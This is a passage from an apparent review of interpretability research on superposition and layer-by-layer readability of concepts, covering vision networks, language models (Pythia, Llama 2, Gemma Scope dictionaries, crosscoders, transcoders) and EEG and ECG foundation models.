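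Cohen and colleagues applied these measures to ImageNet classes in AlexNet. For the most typical tenth of each class's images, judged by their scores, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. The capacity at the pixels was about the same as for unrelated points, and in the last layers it was about ten times as high. Most of the increase came late in the network, in both AlexNet and VGG-16.

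Cohen and colleagues ran two controls. AlexNet with random weights barely improved the capacity, and when they shuffled the images between classes, the geometry stayed constant from layer to layer. So training produced most of the improvement here, unlike in the network for handwritten digits.

To find out which change mattered most, they replaced the manifolds with balls of matching radius and dimension, then kept one of the two at its value for the pixels. Changing the dimension alone gave 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones, while changing the radius alone gave only a small improvement.

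The third influence on capacity is the overlap between classes, measured as the average absolute cosine between their centres. It fell with depth in the trained network but not in the untrained one. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) reports a similar fall in GoogLeNet. Randomising the centres raised AlexNet's capacity, especially in the first layers, where the overlap was greatest.

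This result comes closest of all the capacity results to the superposition account of depth, because overlapping class directions interfere with classification in early layers and overlap less in later ones. But the overlap need not come from a shortage of dimensions. Photographs of fish and of boats both tend to contain water, so the centres of these classes would overlap in an early layer of any width.

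### Intrinsic dimension

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured a different kind of dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of activation vectors while losing little information. For example, a curve in a space of 1,000 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

Their estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so when d is large the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, its median is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for one dimension, 1.07 for ten and 1.007 for a hundred. For N points the estimate is

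d = N / (sum of log μ over all points).

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For images from a single class, the estimate rose and then fell across the layers. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network. For images from all classes together, the estimate in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25. Networks with lower estimates in that layer tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation between estimate and error was 0.94).

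Training was necessary for this pattern. VGG-16 with random weights had an almost flat profile. In a small network trained on digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew considerably in the second half.

The early rise is odd, since one might expect a network to simplify its input from the start. Ansuini and colleagues suspected that irrelevant variation, such as brightness, hides the other dimensions of the input. They tested this by adding a random amount of brightness to each digit image, the same amount for every pixel in an image. The input's estimated dimension dropped from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images showed the rise and fall, although a network of the same design had shown no rise on the original digits.

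*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true dimension can't rise. Nearly all common layers are Lipschitz, which means they never increase the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. Such a map can bend a sheet or flatten it into a line, but it can't turn a sheet into a solid. So the early layers don't add dimensions, and the estimates are wrong even about whether the dimension goes up or down.

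The estimate depends on scale, so it can rise while the true dimension stays the same. If 100 points lie in a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are typically several units apart along the strip and at most 1 unit apart across it, so the estimator returns a dimension of about 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the estimate rises to about 2, although the strip always had two dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect, and in photographs the long axis would be brightness. In that paper's artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

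Schulte and Rügamer found that, in both convolutional networks and transformers, the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They propose that the estimates reflect this spread, which is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Ansuini and colleagues had measured spread in VGG-16 by counting the principal components that make up 90% of the variance. That count had much the same profile before and after training, while the TwoNN estimate changed greatly.

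*Prune and distill* (2022) reports a similar rise and fall across four visual areas of the rat brain. It also uses TwoNN, so the same caution applies.

Neither version of the finding measures superposition. If at most 20 features are active at once, the activation vectors lie in subspaces of at most 20 dimensions each, whether the layer stores 100 features or 10,000. A low intrinsic dimension in a late layer is therefore not evidence that the layer has less superposition.

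### The tunnel effect

The steady improvement that Alain and Bengio measured applies to the classes the network learned to recognise. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained networks on small photographs and recorded the first layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Layers | 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
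|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | layer 4 | |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

They call the remaining layers the tunnel. In the tunnel of the fully connected network and of VGG-19, the number of directions with appreciable variance falls to roughly the number of classes. In VGG-19, the representations of images from the same class also move closer together while the class centres move apart, much as in neural collapse.

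To test how this compression affects classes that the networks had not learned, Masarczyk and colleagues took the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. This decline need not involve any of the five kinds of mixing. A layer may instead have discarded the information that distinguishes the new classes, in which case a dictionary could not recover it.

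The network relies on the tunnel's trained weights, and it performed much worse when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their values before training. But adding layers to the fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel, which still began at the fourth layer.

More classes meant a shorter tunnel, and the ResNet-50 probes fit this trend. With 1,000 classes, their accuracy was 61% after the second-to-last block and 69% after the last, so only the last block passed the 95% mark and there was no tunnel. The effect may therefore be much weaker with large datasets than with small ones. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) also raises this possibility and names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the effect.

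Masarczyk and colleagues also varied the width of their networks, which is another rough test, like He and Su's, of whether crowding delays separation. With a quarter of the usual channels, VGG-19 reached the 95% mark at layer 8 instead of 7, and ResNet-18 at layer 15 instead of 13. Doubling the channels did not change the layer for either network. ResNet-34 needed 20 layers with the usual number of channels, but 24 with either a quarter or double that number.

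Cutting the width to a quarter had only a small effect. This is evidence against crowding as the main obstacle for ten broad classes, though finer distinctions might depend more on width.

### Position, pose and other unlabelled properties

In the ring of four pixels, the neurons before the final sum show both which object is present and, for object A, where it is. After the sum, only the object's identity remains. A network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve their position or pose, so these properties might be harder to read in deeper layers.

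DiCarlo and Cox argued that a good representation of objects doesn't have to discard information such as pose. They drew five flat manifolds, one for each object, in a seven-dimensional space. For each object, some direction separated it from the others, and a further projection lined up the poses of all five. A linear probe could then read the pose without being given the object's identity.

Cohen and colleagues found that after the first layers of AlexNet, the directions along which different objects vary became less aligned with each other. If turning a cat and turning a dog change the activation vector in unrelated directions, a pose probe trained on cats will not work on dogs. As in the earlier example with age and illness, the classes would then be easier to separate, but pose and identity would be less disentangled. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether pose could be read from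 AlexNet.

An unlabelled property can also remain readable until very late in a network. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of human neurons. It learned to tell healthy neurons from those with three Parkinson's mutations. The images showed nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes, but not the dye that marks dead cells. Park and colleagues then used linear regression on each of the last three layers to predict the share of dead cells.

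All three layers predicted it better than chance. The second-last layer did best, with an R² of up to 0.52 for one of the mutations. At the last layer the R² dropped sharply, along with the number of directions in use. As in the tunnel, the last step towards the labels removed information about something other than the labels. The comparison covers only three layers near the end, so it doesn't show how the property became readable.

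### Dictionaries on medical images

Probes and manifold measures describe how concepts are arranged, but they don't count features. Dictionaries trained on every layer with the same settings could show whether early layers are more crowded. Two recent studies of medical images each trained dictionaries on a single layer, so they can compare latents with neurons but not early layers with later ones.

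Park and colleagues trained Gated SAEs on the 512-dimensional layer that best predicted cell death. Some channels of the original network responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while SAE latents responded to single structures such as the nuclear envelope. As the dictionary grew, its code used more independent directions than the original layer did. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the SAE had separated concepts packed into overlapping directions.

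That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A wide ReLU layer with random weights would also produce more independent directions than its input, and Park and colleagues' comparison of dictionary sizes doesn't rule out this explanation. A rotation alone could explain the mixed channels. The sparse code also didn't make the mutations easier to read. Linear probes scored 88 to 90% on it, compared with 90.3% on the original activations. For the images of individual latents, Park and colleagues used a dictionary that left 72% of the variance unexplained, so it may have missed much of what the layer represents.

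In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to the last layer of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports. The SAE had 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions and explained 98% of the variance, though 30% of the latents were dead. To measure how specific each unit was, they computed its correlations with a list of medical findings and took the entropy of their relative sizes. The average was 2.25 bits for latents and 2.38 bits for the original neurons, equivalent to spreading the correlation evenly over 4.8 and 5.2 findings respectively, so the latents were slightly more specific.

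They also asked a medical language model to describe each unit from the images that activated it most strongly, and then to pick out other activating images using only that description. For latents, 21 different descriptions, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", gave an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for neurons. But there were about eleven times as many live latents as neurons, so if the test covered all of them, the share with a good description was about 0.4% for both. The latents were probably still somewhat clearer, because this count leaves out duplicate descriptions and the full distribution of scores favoured the latents.

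Renzulli and colleagues also tested the linear representation hypothesis. They placed two X-rays in opposite corners of one image and found that its activation vector was close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the separate X-rays, with an average cosine of 0.97. They interpreted this as support for superposition, but features can also add up in a layer that has enough dimensions for all of them. The network's design may be enough to explain the result. A standard ResNet averages its last grid of vectors over all positions, so two pictures in separate corners would give roughly the average of their vectors, whatever features they contained.

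## Evidence from language models

A language model looks up a word's first vector without using context, so an ambiguous word such as "bank" starts with the same vector for all its senses.

### One vector for several senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains. They studied word2vec, GloVe and similar methods, which are simpler than transformers and learn a single vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. They argued that an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each sense had its own spelling:

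v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

Each sense's weight is the fraction of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If "bank" means a lender 80% of the time and a riverside 20% of the time, its vector is about 0.8 times the lender vector plus 0.2 times the riverside vector.

The argument assumes a simplified model of how text arises, in which a word's vector equals the average of the vectors around it, transformed by the same linear map for every word. The average over all contexts of "bank" combines the average over its money contexts and the average over its river contexts, weighted by how common each kind of context is. A linear map preserves this weighting.

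To test this, Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words whose senses they knew. They picked 1,000 random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and trained vectors for the invented words. With GloVe, these vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted weighted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. Two random directions in their 300-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

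Sparse coding could then recover many of a word's senses. Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 directions and represented each word with at most five of them. The five for "tie" lay near words for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction is a mistake, and the fourth or fifth direction chosen for a word was often wrong. In a test on 200 ambiguous words, a program based on these directions picked four senses from a list of 20 for each word. About 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses, which is similar to how non-native English speakers did.

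Arora and colleagues call this linear superposition. All the senses of "bank" add to its vector every time the word occurs, whereas a feature such as "is in French" adds to the activation vector only when the text is in French. Sparse coding can therefore list the senses of "bank", but no decoder can determine from the word's vector which sense a particular sentence uses, which is a different problem from interference between features.

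### How context can select a sense

In a transformer, attention can supply the information needed to tell which sense of a word is meant. Suppose the lender sense of "bank" has the direction (1, 0), the riverside sense has the direction (0, 1), and the word starts as (0.8, 0.2). If attention adds (1, 0) from a nearby "loan", the vector becomes (1.8, 0.2). If it adds (0, 1) from a nearby "river", the vector becomes (0.8, 1.2). The first coordinate minus the second is now 1.6 in the "loan" sentence and −0.4 in the "river" sentence, so a linear probe can separate the senses. The layer does this without a nonlinear step and without moving the two sense directions apart.

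Real transformers distinguish uses of the same token by context. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-billion-parameter model that responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The initial vector for "return" is the same in every language, so the neuron must depend on information that attention brought from other tokens.

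### Neurons in early and middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron in a large search of seven Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse probes to the models' MLP neurons for more than 100 yes-no features, including a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. They limited the number of neurons each probe could use, with limits ranging from 256 down to one.

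Researchers tested early layers on 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose words mean something different together than apart. Many single neurons seemed to detect a term almost perfectly, responding to "prime factors", for example, but not to "prime" or "factors" in other pairs. But in a much larger sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Looking only at the examples that activated a neuron most strongly would have hidden this. For one neuron, 16 of the top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

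A few such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", and the sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. A rough calculation shows why this can work. If each neuron responds to a random 1,000 out of a million phrases, the expected number of other phrases that activate all three is 0.001.

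Phrases suit this scheme because only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so pairs never interfere with each other as two features active at once would. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Suppose a plane holds 100 directions spaced evenly around a circle, only one of which is active at a time. Neighbouring directions are 3.6 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.998. A neuron that outputs 1 for its own direction and 0 for its neighbours needs a weight vector of length 507 and a constant of −506. If the plane held only four directions, at right angles, a length of 1 and a constant of 0 would be enough. Crowded features therefore need large weights and strongly negative constants. In every model, neurons in roughly the first quarter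 of the MLP layers stood out for having both.

This pattern suggests superposition but doesn't establish it, because a neuron that detects only one conjunction also needs a negative constant. In the XOR example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) detects a single conjunction and has a constant of −1. Early layers that mainly detect pairs of tokens might therefore show some of the same pattern without superposition.

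Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to have a single role, such as responding to French text, Go code or US patent documents. They had expected features that describe a whole passage to have their own neurons. Such a feature is active on nearly every token of the passage, alongside everything else the text expresses, so interference would be harmful. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised the error by only 0.2%.

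Even these neurons may not be perfectly dedicated to one feature. The French neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French, and a neuron could respond to something too rare to appear in any sample.

Gurnee and colleagues' examples from early layers are phrases, while those from middle layers are properties of whole passages. The contrast between the layers resembles the superposition account of depth, in which features are crowded in early layers and separate in later ones, but the researchers did not follow one concept from a crowded early representation to a dedicated later one. Shi and colleagues also point out that Gurnee's group did not try to show that any layer had more features than neurons.

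A probe can also need several neurons for a reason other than superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, the person's gender and the person's sport. A probe for "living female soccer player" would need all three, even though each has a clear meaning. Similarly, three neurons that together detect "social security" could in principle each detect a simpler property, with only this phrase having all three.

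### Assembling words from tokens

Many ordinary words also consist of several tokens. "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard" in Pythia's vocabulary, so no single initial vector represents the university. Researchers call combining such pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits the term to earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, and shows that parts of the process can be seen in a model's weights without running the model on any text.

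Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They split 8,933 English words that are normally single tokens into two pieces each, and used the vector that the model computes for the intact word as the correct answer. Their score is the cosine between that vector and the vector at the last piece of the split word, measured near the end of the network.

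Some splits work much better than others. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" scored 0.91, while "error" split into "err" and "or" scored 0.48. Splits with higher scores also changed the model's predictions less often. The most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time for the best fifth of splits, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

Busigin and Pinter then copied activations at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. "Poor" and "error" share their last token, so any difference at that position has to come from the first token through attention. "Folder" and "food", split after "fo", share their first token, so attention copies nearly the same information in both. The results for the network's second layer were:

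| Pairs of words | Gap closed by copying attention output | Gap closed by copying MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Same last token ("poor", "error") | 53% | less than 28% |
| Same first token ("folder", "food") | 1% | 53% |

Attention brings information about the first token to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the token already there. Before the second layer, copying any component at the last position had no effect because the vector there contained nothing about the first token. The word was hard to read at that stage because the information was at another position, not because features overlapped.

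The effect is much weaker for ordinary neighbouring words. When Busigin and Pinter did the same with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

The three most important attention heads wrote vectors that barely resembled the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.05. Removing the second layer's MLP output lowered the average score for successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, while removing the output of an MLP after the fourth layer left it above 0.93.

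The same two stages appeared in the first 6 to 30% of layers in twelve models from eight families. The depth depended on how the model represents word order. Models that rotate the vectors used in attention according to position needed one to five layers, while models that add a learned vector for each position needed five to ten. A third token added about three layers in Llama 2, and each further token added less than one.

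Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, describe the second stage as retrieval from an inner lexicon. In 85% of the words they tested, an MLP added a vector that favoured the whole word before the word became readable from the residual stream. Busigin and Pinter object that retrieval should be all or nothing, whereas the score rose smoothly when they multiplied the second layer's MLP output by factors from 0 to 1. But an average over many words would rise smoothly even if each word jumped at a different threshold. Kaplan and colleagues also have in mind a soft lexicon that adds up several vectors to form a word, so the two accounts may be closer than they seem.

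The Pythia neurons suggest that early layers use superposition to detect phrases. If so, these layers use superposition while making concepts readable, and it is part of how the model assembles words. Treating superposition only as an obstacle that later layers remove would then be misleading.

### Where readability peaks

In ResNet-50, probes for the object classes improved almost steadily up to the last block. Kaplan and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 2, using several ways of reading a word from the vector of its last token:

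| What they tried to read | Method | Best layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tokens form a real word | Compare with the four nearest labelled vectors | 13 | 89% |
| A common word split artificially | Find the nearest token embedding | about 15 | over 80% |
| A common word with a typing error | Find the nearest token embedding | about 15 | about 40% |
| A word that always has several tokens | Insert the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat it | 5 to 7 | 64% |

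The first task used false words, made by shuffling the tokens of real ones while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and slipped after layer 20. At the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete, accuracy reached only 61%. The model therefore distinguishes complete words from familiar strings of tokens.

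All four results decline after their peak, but the peak ranges from layer 5 to layer 15 depending on the words and the method. Inserting a vector into a new prompt works only if the early layers can process it, and a vector from a late layer may no longer be in a form they can use. For about 23% of the words with several tokens, Llama 2 failed to repeat the word whichever layer the inserted vector came from.

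The method can also cause a decline when the concept is still linearly separable. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for real words and −1 for false ones, and 300 unrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1. The unrelated coordinates contribute about 600 to the squared distance between two vectors, with a typical variation of 49. The difference between a real and a false word adds only 4, so a word's nearest vectors are almost useless for telling whether it is real. A linear probe can still separate the two groups perfectly by using only the first coordinate. If late layers add more unrelated variation, comparing nearest vectors will work less well even if the coordinate that distinguishes real from false words is unchanged.

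Kaplan and colleagues suspect that late layers begin to represent the next token instead of the current one. Let c be the embedding of the current word and n that of the predicted next word, both of length 1 and at right angles. If the layers gradually add a prediction of strength s, the vector is

h = c + s × n.

The embedding nearest to h is c when s is below 1 and n when s is above 1. The dot product of h with c is 1 for every s, so a test based on the nearest embedding would miss the current word once s exceeds 1, even though it is still present in h.

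The middle layers stand out in other measurements too. In 2025, Skean and colleagues reported that middle layers often give the best general-purpose representations of text, and Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of language-model representations rises in the middle of the network. The doubts about such estimates in vision models also apply here, although attention could cause a real increase in the intrinsic dimension of a single token's vector.

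According to He and Su's law of next-token prediction, each layer reduces the error of a linear prediction of the next token by about the same factor, from the first layer to the last. A network can follow this law and still have a peak in the middle, because the two patterns concern different targets. In the example above, a steadily growing s makes the next word easier to read with each layer, while the current word's embedding stops being the nearest one halfway through.

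Language models are trained to predict the next token, as image networks are trained to predict object classes. As in ResNet-50, later layers make this target easier to read. Other concepts, such as whether a string of tokens is a word, become easier to read from layer to layer only in the early part of the network.

### Dictionaries for every layer

Several groups have trained dictionaries throughout a language model. *Gemma Scope* has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and part of a third. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) has 256 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They cover four places in each of the 32 layers, including the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 or 128,000 latents for 4,096 dimensions.

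Latents in the middle layers often respond to broad themes. He et al. examined 36 neighbouring layer 15 latents from three dictionaries and found that all 36 concerned wars, pandemics, disasters or other threats to humanity. The widest dictionary had a latent just for Brexit, while the smaller ones had only a more general latent for historical movements. Any two of the 36 directions had a cosine of at least 0.28, whereas the largest cosine among 32,000 random directions in the same space was 0.09. Related latents therefore overlap much more than they would if the model only spread its features out as evenly as possible. Prieto et al. found a similar overlap among word directions.

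Other middle-layer latents correspond to operations instead of themes. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents after layer 12 of a Gemma 2 model that were consistently active when the model copied a word from earlier in a prompt. They found only four or five in each of three dictionaries. For a task that required applying made-up rules, they found between 20 and 78. A few of these latents were active in several tasks. A description of an operation, such as "copies the word that came next last time", fits them better than a description of any property of the text.

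Latents can also describe a computation more compactly than neurons. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. According to Shi and colleagues, about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the calculation also included the part of the activations that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, and removing that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The advantage over neurons also does not show superposition, because features that were only rotated relative to the neurons would be spread across many neurons too.

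He et al. had a language model score 128 random latents from each of several dictionaries, in layers 7, 15 and 23. In a manual check, about 10% had no recognisable meaning. Comparing the scores across layers may not show where features become clearer, because the scores depend only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. They can therefore miss polysemantic latents, just as top examples hid the other roles of the "prime factors" neurons.

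The total number of latents isn't a count of the model's features. If a feature appears in layer 4 and persists in the residual stream to layer 32, the dictionaries for those layers may learn it 29 times, once for each layer. Each dictionary is trained separately, so researchers have to work out which latents in different layers represent the same feature.

### Following a feature through the layers

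A crosscoder avoids this duplication by using one code for several layers. In its most general form, it computes

z = ReLU(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + … + U_Lh_L + b)

from the activation vectors h₁ to h_L of L layers, and reconstructs each layer l as

ĥ_l = c_l + z₁D_{1,l} + … + z_nD_{n,l}.

Each latent i in a crosscoder has a single activation z_i but a separate vector D_{i,l} for each layer l. The length of D_{i,l} measures how strongly the latent contributes to layer l, and a change in its direction between layers means that the network represents the feature differently in them. Lindsey and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it on a model with 18 layers. Shi and colleagues report that the crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents. At large scale, however, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

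Many of its latents had substantial directions in most layers, and the directions drifted with depth. This is possibly because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of a feature and no single layer's output represents it clearly. Suppose four MLPs each add 0.25 along the same direction. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.3, a dictionary for any one of the four outputs leaves the feature in its reconstruction error, because the contribution is smaller than λ. After the fourth MLP, the residual stream contains the feature at strength 1, and a dictionary for the residual stream gives the feature an activation of 0.7.

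He and colleagues conjecture that this explains a pattern in Llama Scope, where dictionaries for the residual stream generally did better than those for attention or MLP outputs. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. Their measure of explained variance divides the error by the squared length of the vector, without subtracting the average vector. If a layer's vectors share a constant part of length 10 and vary around it by 1, reproducing the constant part alone scores 99%. Dictionaries for the residual stream would therefore score higher if its vectors have a larger constant part than attention and MLP outputs do. This would not explain why the residual stream dictionaries also disturbed the model's predictions less.

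A gradual increase in a feature's strength across layers doesn't prove that several layers form the feature jointly. In one network, four layers might each independently add 0.25 to its strength. In another, the first layer might compute the whole feature at strength 0.25, and the next three might detect it and add 0.25 each. The strength after each layer is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in both networks, so a crosscoder could find the same latent. Lindsey and colleagues accept both readings of their result.

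Removing the first layer's contribution could distinguish the two cases. It would leave 0.75 in the first network but nothing in the second, because the later layers would have no feature to amplify. In a real model, self-repair by later layers could make the difference harder to detect.

Transcoders address the computation itself. A transcoder is a sparse network that takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so that researchers can study it in place of the MLP. If latent i in one layer is active at strength z_i and writes along D_i, its direct contribution to a latent j in a later layer is

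z_i × (D_i · u_j),

where u_j is the row of weights that latent j uses to read the residual stream. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. This makes connections easier to trace than through an MLP, whose response to one feature depends on everything else in the input. The result applies to the real model only as far as the transcoder is accurate, and researchers disagree about that. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat ordinary sparse autoencoders, while the Gemma Scope team found them worse in six layers of Gemma 2.

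A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream in one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can therefore amplify a feature over several layers without a copy in each. Shi and colleagues mention a seven-step chain of separate latents that Ameisen and colleagues could replace with cross-layer latents in the chain's first layer.

To follow a computation on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with these transcoders and add the remaining error at each layer. The replacement reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the added errors make up for what the transcoders miss. It also keeps the attention patterns, which determine how much each token receives from the others, fixed at their original values, so it can't explain how the model computed them. This limitation may matter little for assembling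 words, since Busigin and Pinter found that almost none of the effect came from swapping attention patterns between runs, and nearly all of it came from swapping the content that attention copied from the first token.

The transcoders can also divide a computation very finely. When a model added numbers, each sum had its own latent, like an entry in a table. They also do not show how many features a model has. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues describe, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders.

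A feature that several layers form jointly need not be in superposition. Four layers of 1,000 dimensions each have up to 4,000 dimensions together, so 3,000 features spread over all four layers could still have perpendicular directions. The real limit would be lower, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward and some of the dimensions therefore repeat each other. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features can fit when several layers represent them together.

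## Evidence from models of brain and heart signals

Foundation models for EEG and for the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, are large networks that learn from thousands of hours of recordings, mostly by filling in hidden parts. Researchers then adapt them to particular tasks. The clearest evidence that concepts become easier to read in deeper layers of these models comes from heart diagnoses. In models of brain signals, the layer where a concept is easiest to read depends on the concept and the model.

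### What the first vectors contain

EEG models usually split each electrode's signal into one-second patches. CSFM, an ECG model, uses patches of a tenth of a second, so a ten-second recording from the standard 12 leads becomes 1,200 patches. A heartbeat takes close to a second, so no patch contains a whole heartbeat.

An electrode records the sum of the voltages that reach it. In EEG, these include rhythms such as alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second), a broad background that gets weaker at higher frequencies, and artifacts from blinks and muscles. REVE starts with a linear map, so its first vector for a patch is the sum of the vectors that the sources would produce separately. The background also has power at alpha frequencies, so the background and the alpha rhythm overlap however wide the layer is.

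A linear readout also can't separate strong rhythms from weak ones, because a patch can begin at any point in the wave. The wave averages to zero over all starting points, so the readout has the same average for strong waves as for weak ones, as with the objects in the ring of four pixels. Separating them requires a nonlinear step, such as squaring the outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and adding the results. CBraMod, another EEG transformer, takes such a step before its first layer by computing the energy at each frequency.

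EEG also differs from person to person. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* examined LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on four small datasets. Differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variance in the models' vectors as they would in random vectors. Removing the broad background from the recordings made probes for identity 9 to 19 percentage points less accurate in LaBraM and CBraMod, but had no measurable effect in REVE.

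Many medical labels rarely change within a person. In a dataset on chronic stress, 14 of 17 people had the same label in all their recordings. An earlier evaluation found a balanced accuracy of 90% when the same people were in the training and test data. When the people were different, three foundation models scored 43 to 50%, no better than chance. The high score may therefore have come from recognising people seen in training rather than from detecting stress.

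For labels that vary within a person, removing the linear directions for identity raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points. This gain resembles the effect of removing interference, but it doesn't show that the layer had too few dimensions. Each of these datasets had only 36 people, so a probe could have learned differences between individuals instead of the label.

### Readability by layer in EEG models

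*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes probes at every layer of three models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM. The probes predicted 63 properties that researchers normally calculate from the signal, such as the power of a rhythm or the synchrony between electrodes. The layers that gave the best predictions were mostly in the lower to middle part of CSBrain and CBraMod, but covered a wider range in LaBraM. The probes were best at predicting properties of the frequency spectrum, with a median R² of 0.7 to 0.85.

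An early peak makes sense for properties of short stretches of signal, especially in CBraMod, which receives the energy at each frequency as an input. But it is still evidence against a general rule that brain-signal concepts keep getting easier to read up to the last layer.

The same researchers then erased each property from the layer where it was easiest to read. This significantly lowered performance in 648 of the 945 combinations of model, task and property. In another 199, the probe could read the property but the erasure test did not confirm that the model relied on it. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found, for example, that LaBraM strongly encoded which electrode a signal came from, but this did not influence its classifications.

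In all three models that *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* covers, probe scores for chronic stress fell steadily towards chance from layer to layer. Researchers have not established an EEG marker of chronic stress, so the higher scores in the early layers may not have reflected stress at all.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a labelled task, complicates comparisons between layers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared probes on the models REVE and NeuroRVQ before and after fine-tuning. The results were similar in early blocks but tended to differ in middle to late ones. A label that is easy to read near the end of a fine-tuned model may therefore be easy to read because the model was trained on it. The probe's input also affects where task information is found. In the models that had not been fine-tuned, probes detected it in earlier blocks when they received the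 vectors from all positions instead of their average.

### Dictionaries for three EEG encoders

The largest study of EEG dictionaries by layer used recordings from 3,036 people, about 30% of them abnormal. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three encoders:

| Encoder | Layers | Dimensions | Original training task | Hours of recordings |
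|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 3 | 128 | Match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals | 585,000 |
| REVE | 22 | 512 | Reconstruct hidden parts of the EEG | 60,000 |
| LaBraM | 12 | 200 | Predict codes for hidden patches | 2,500 |

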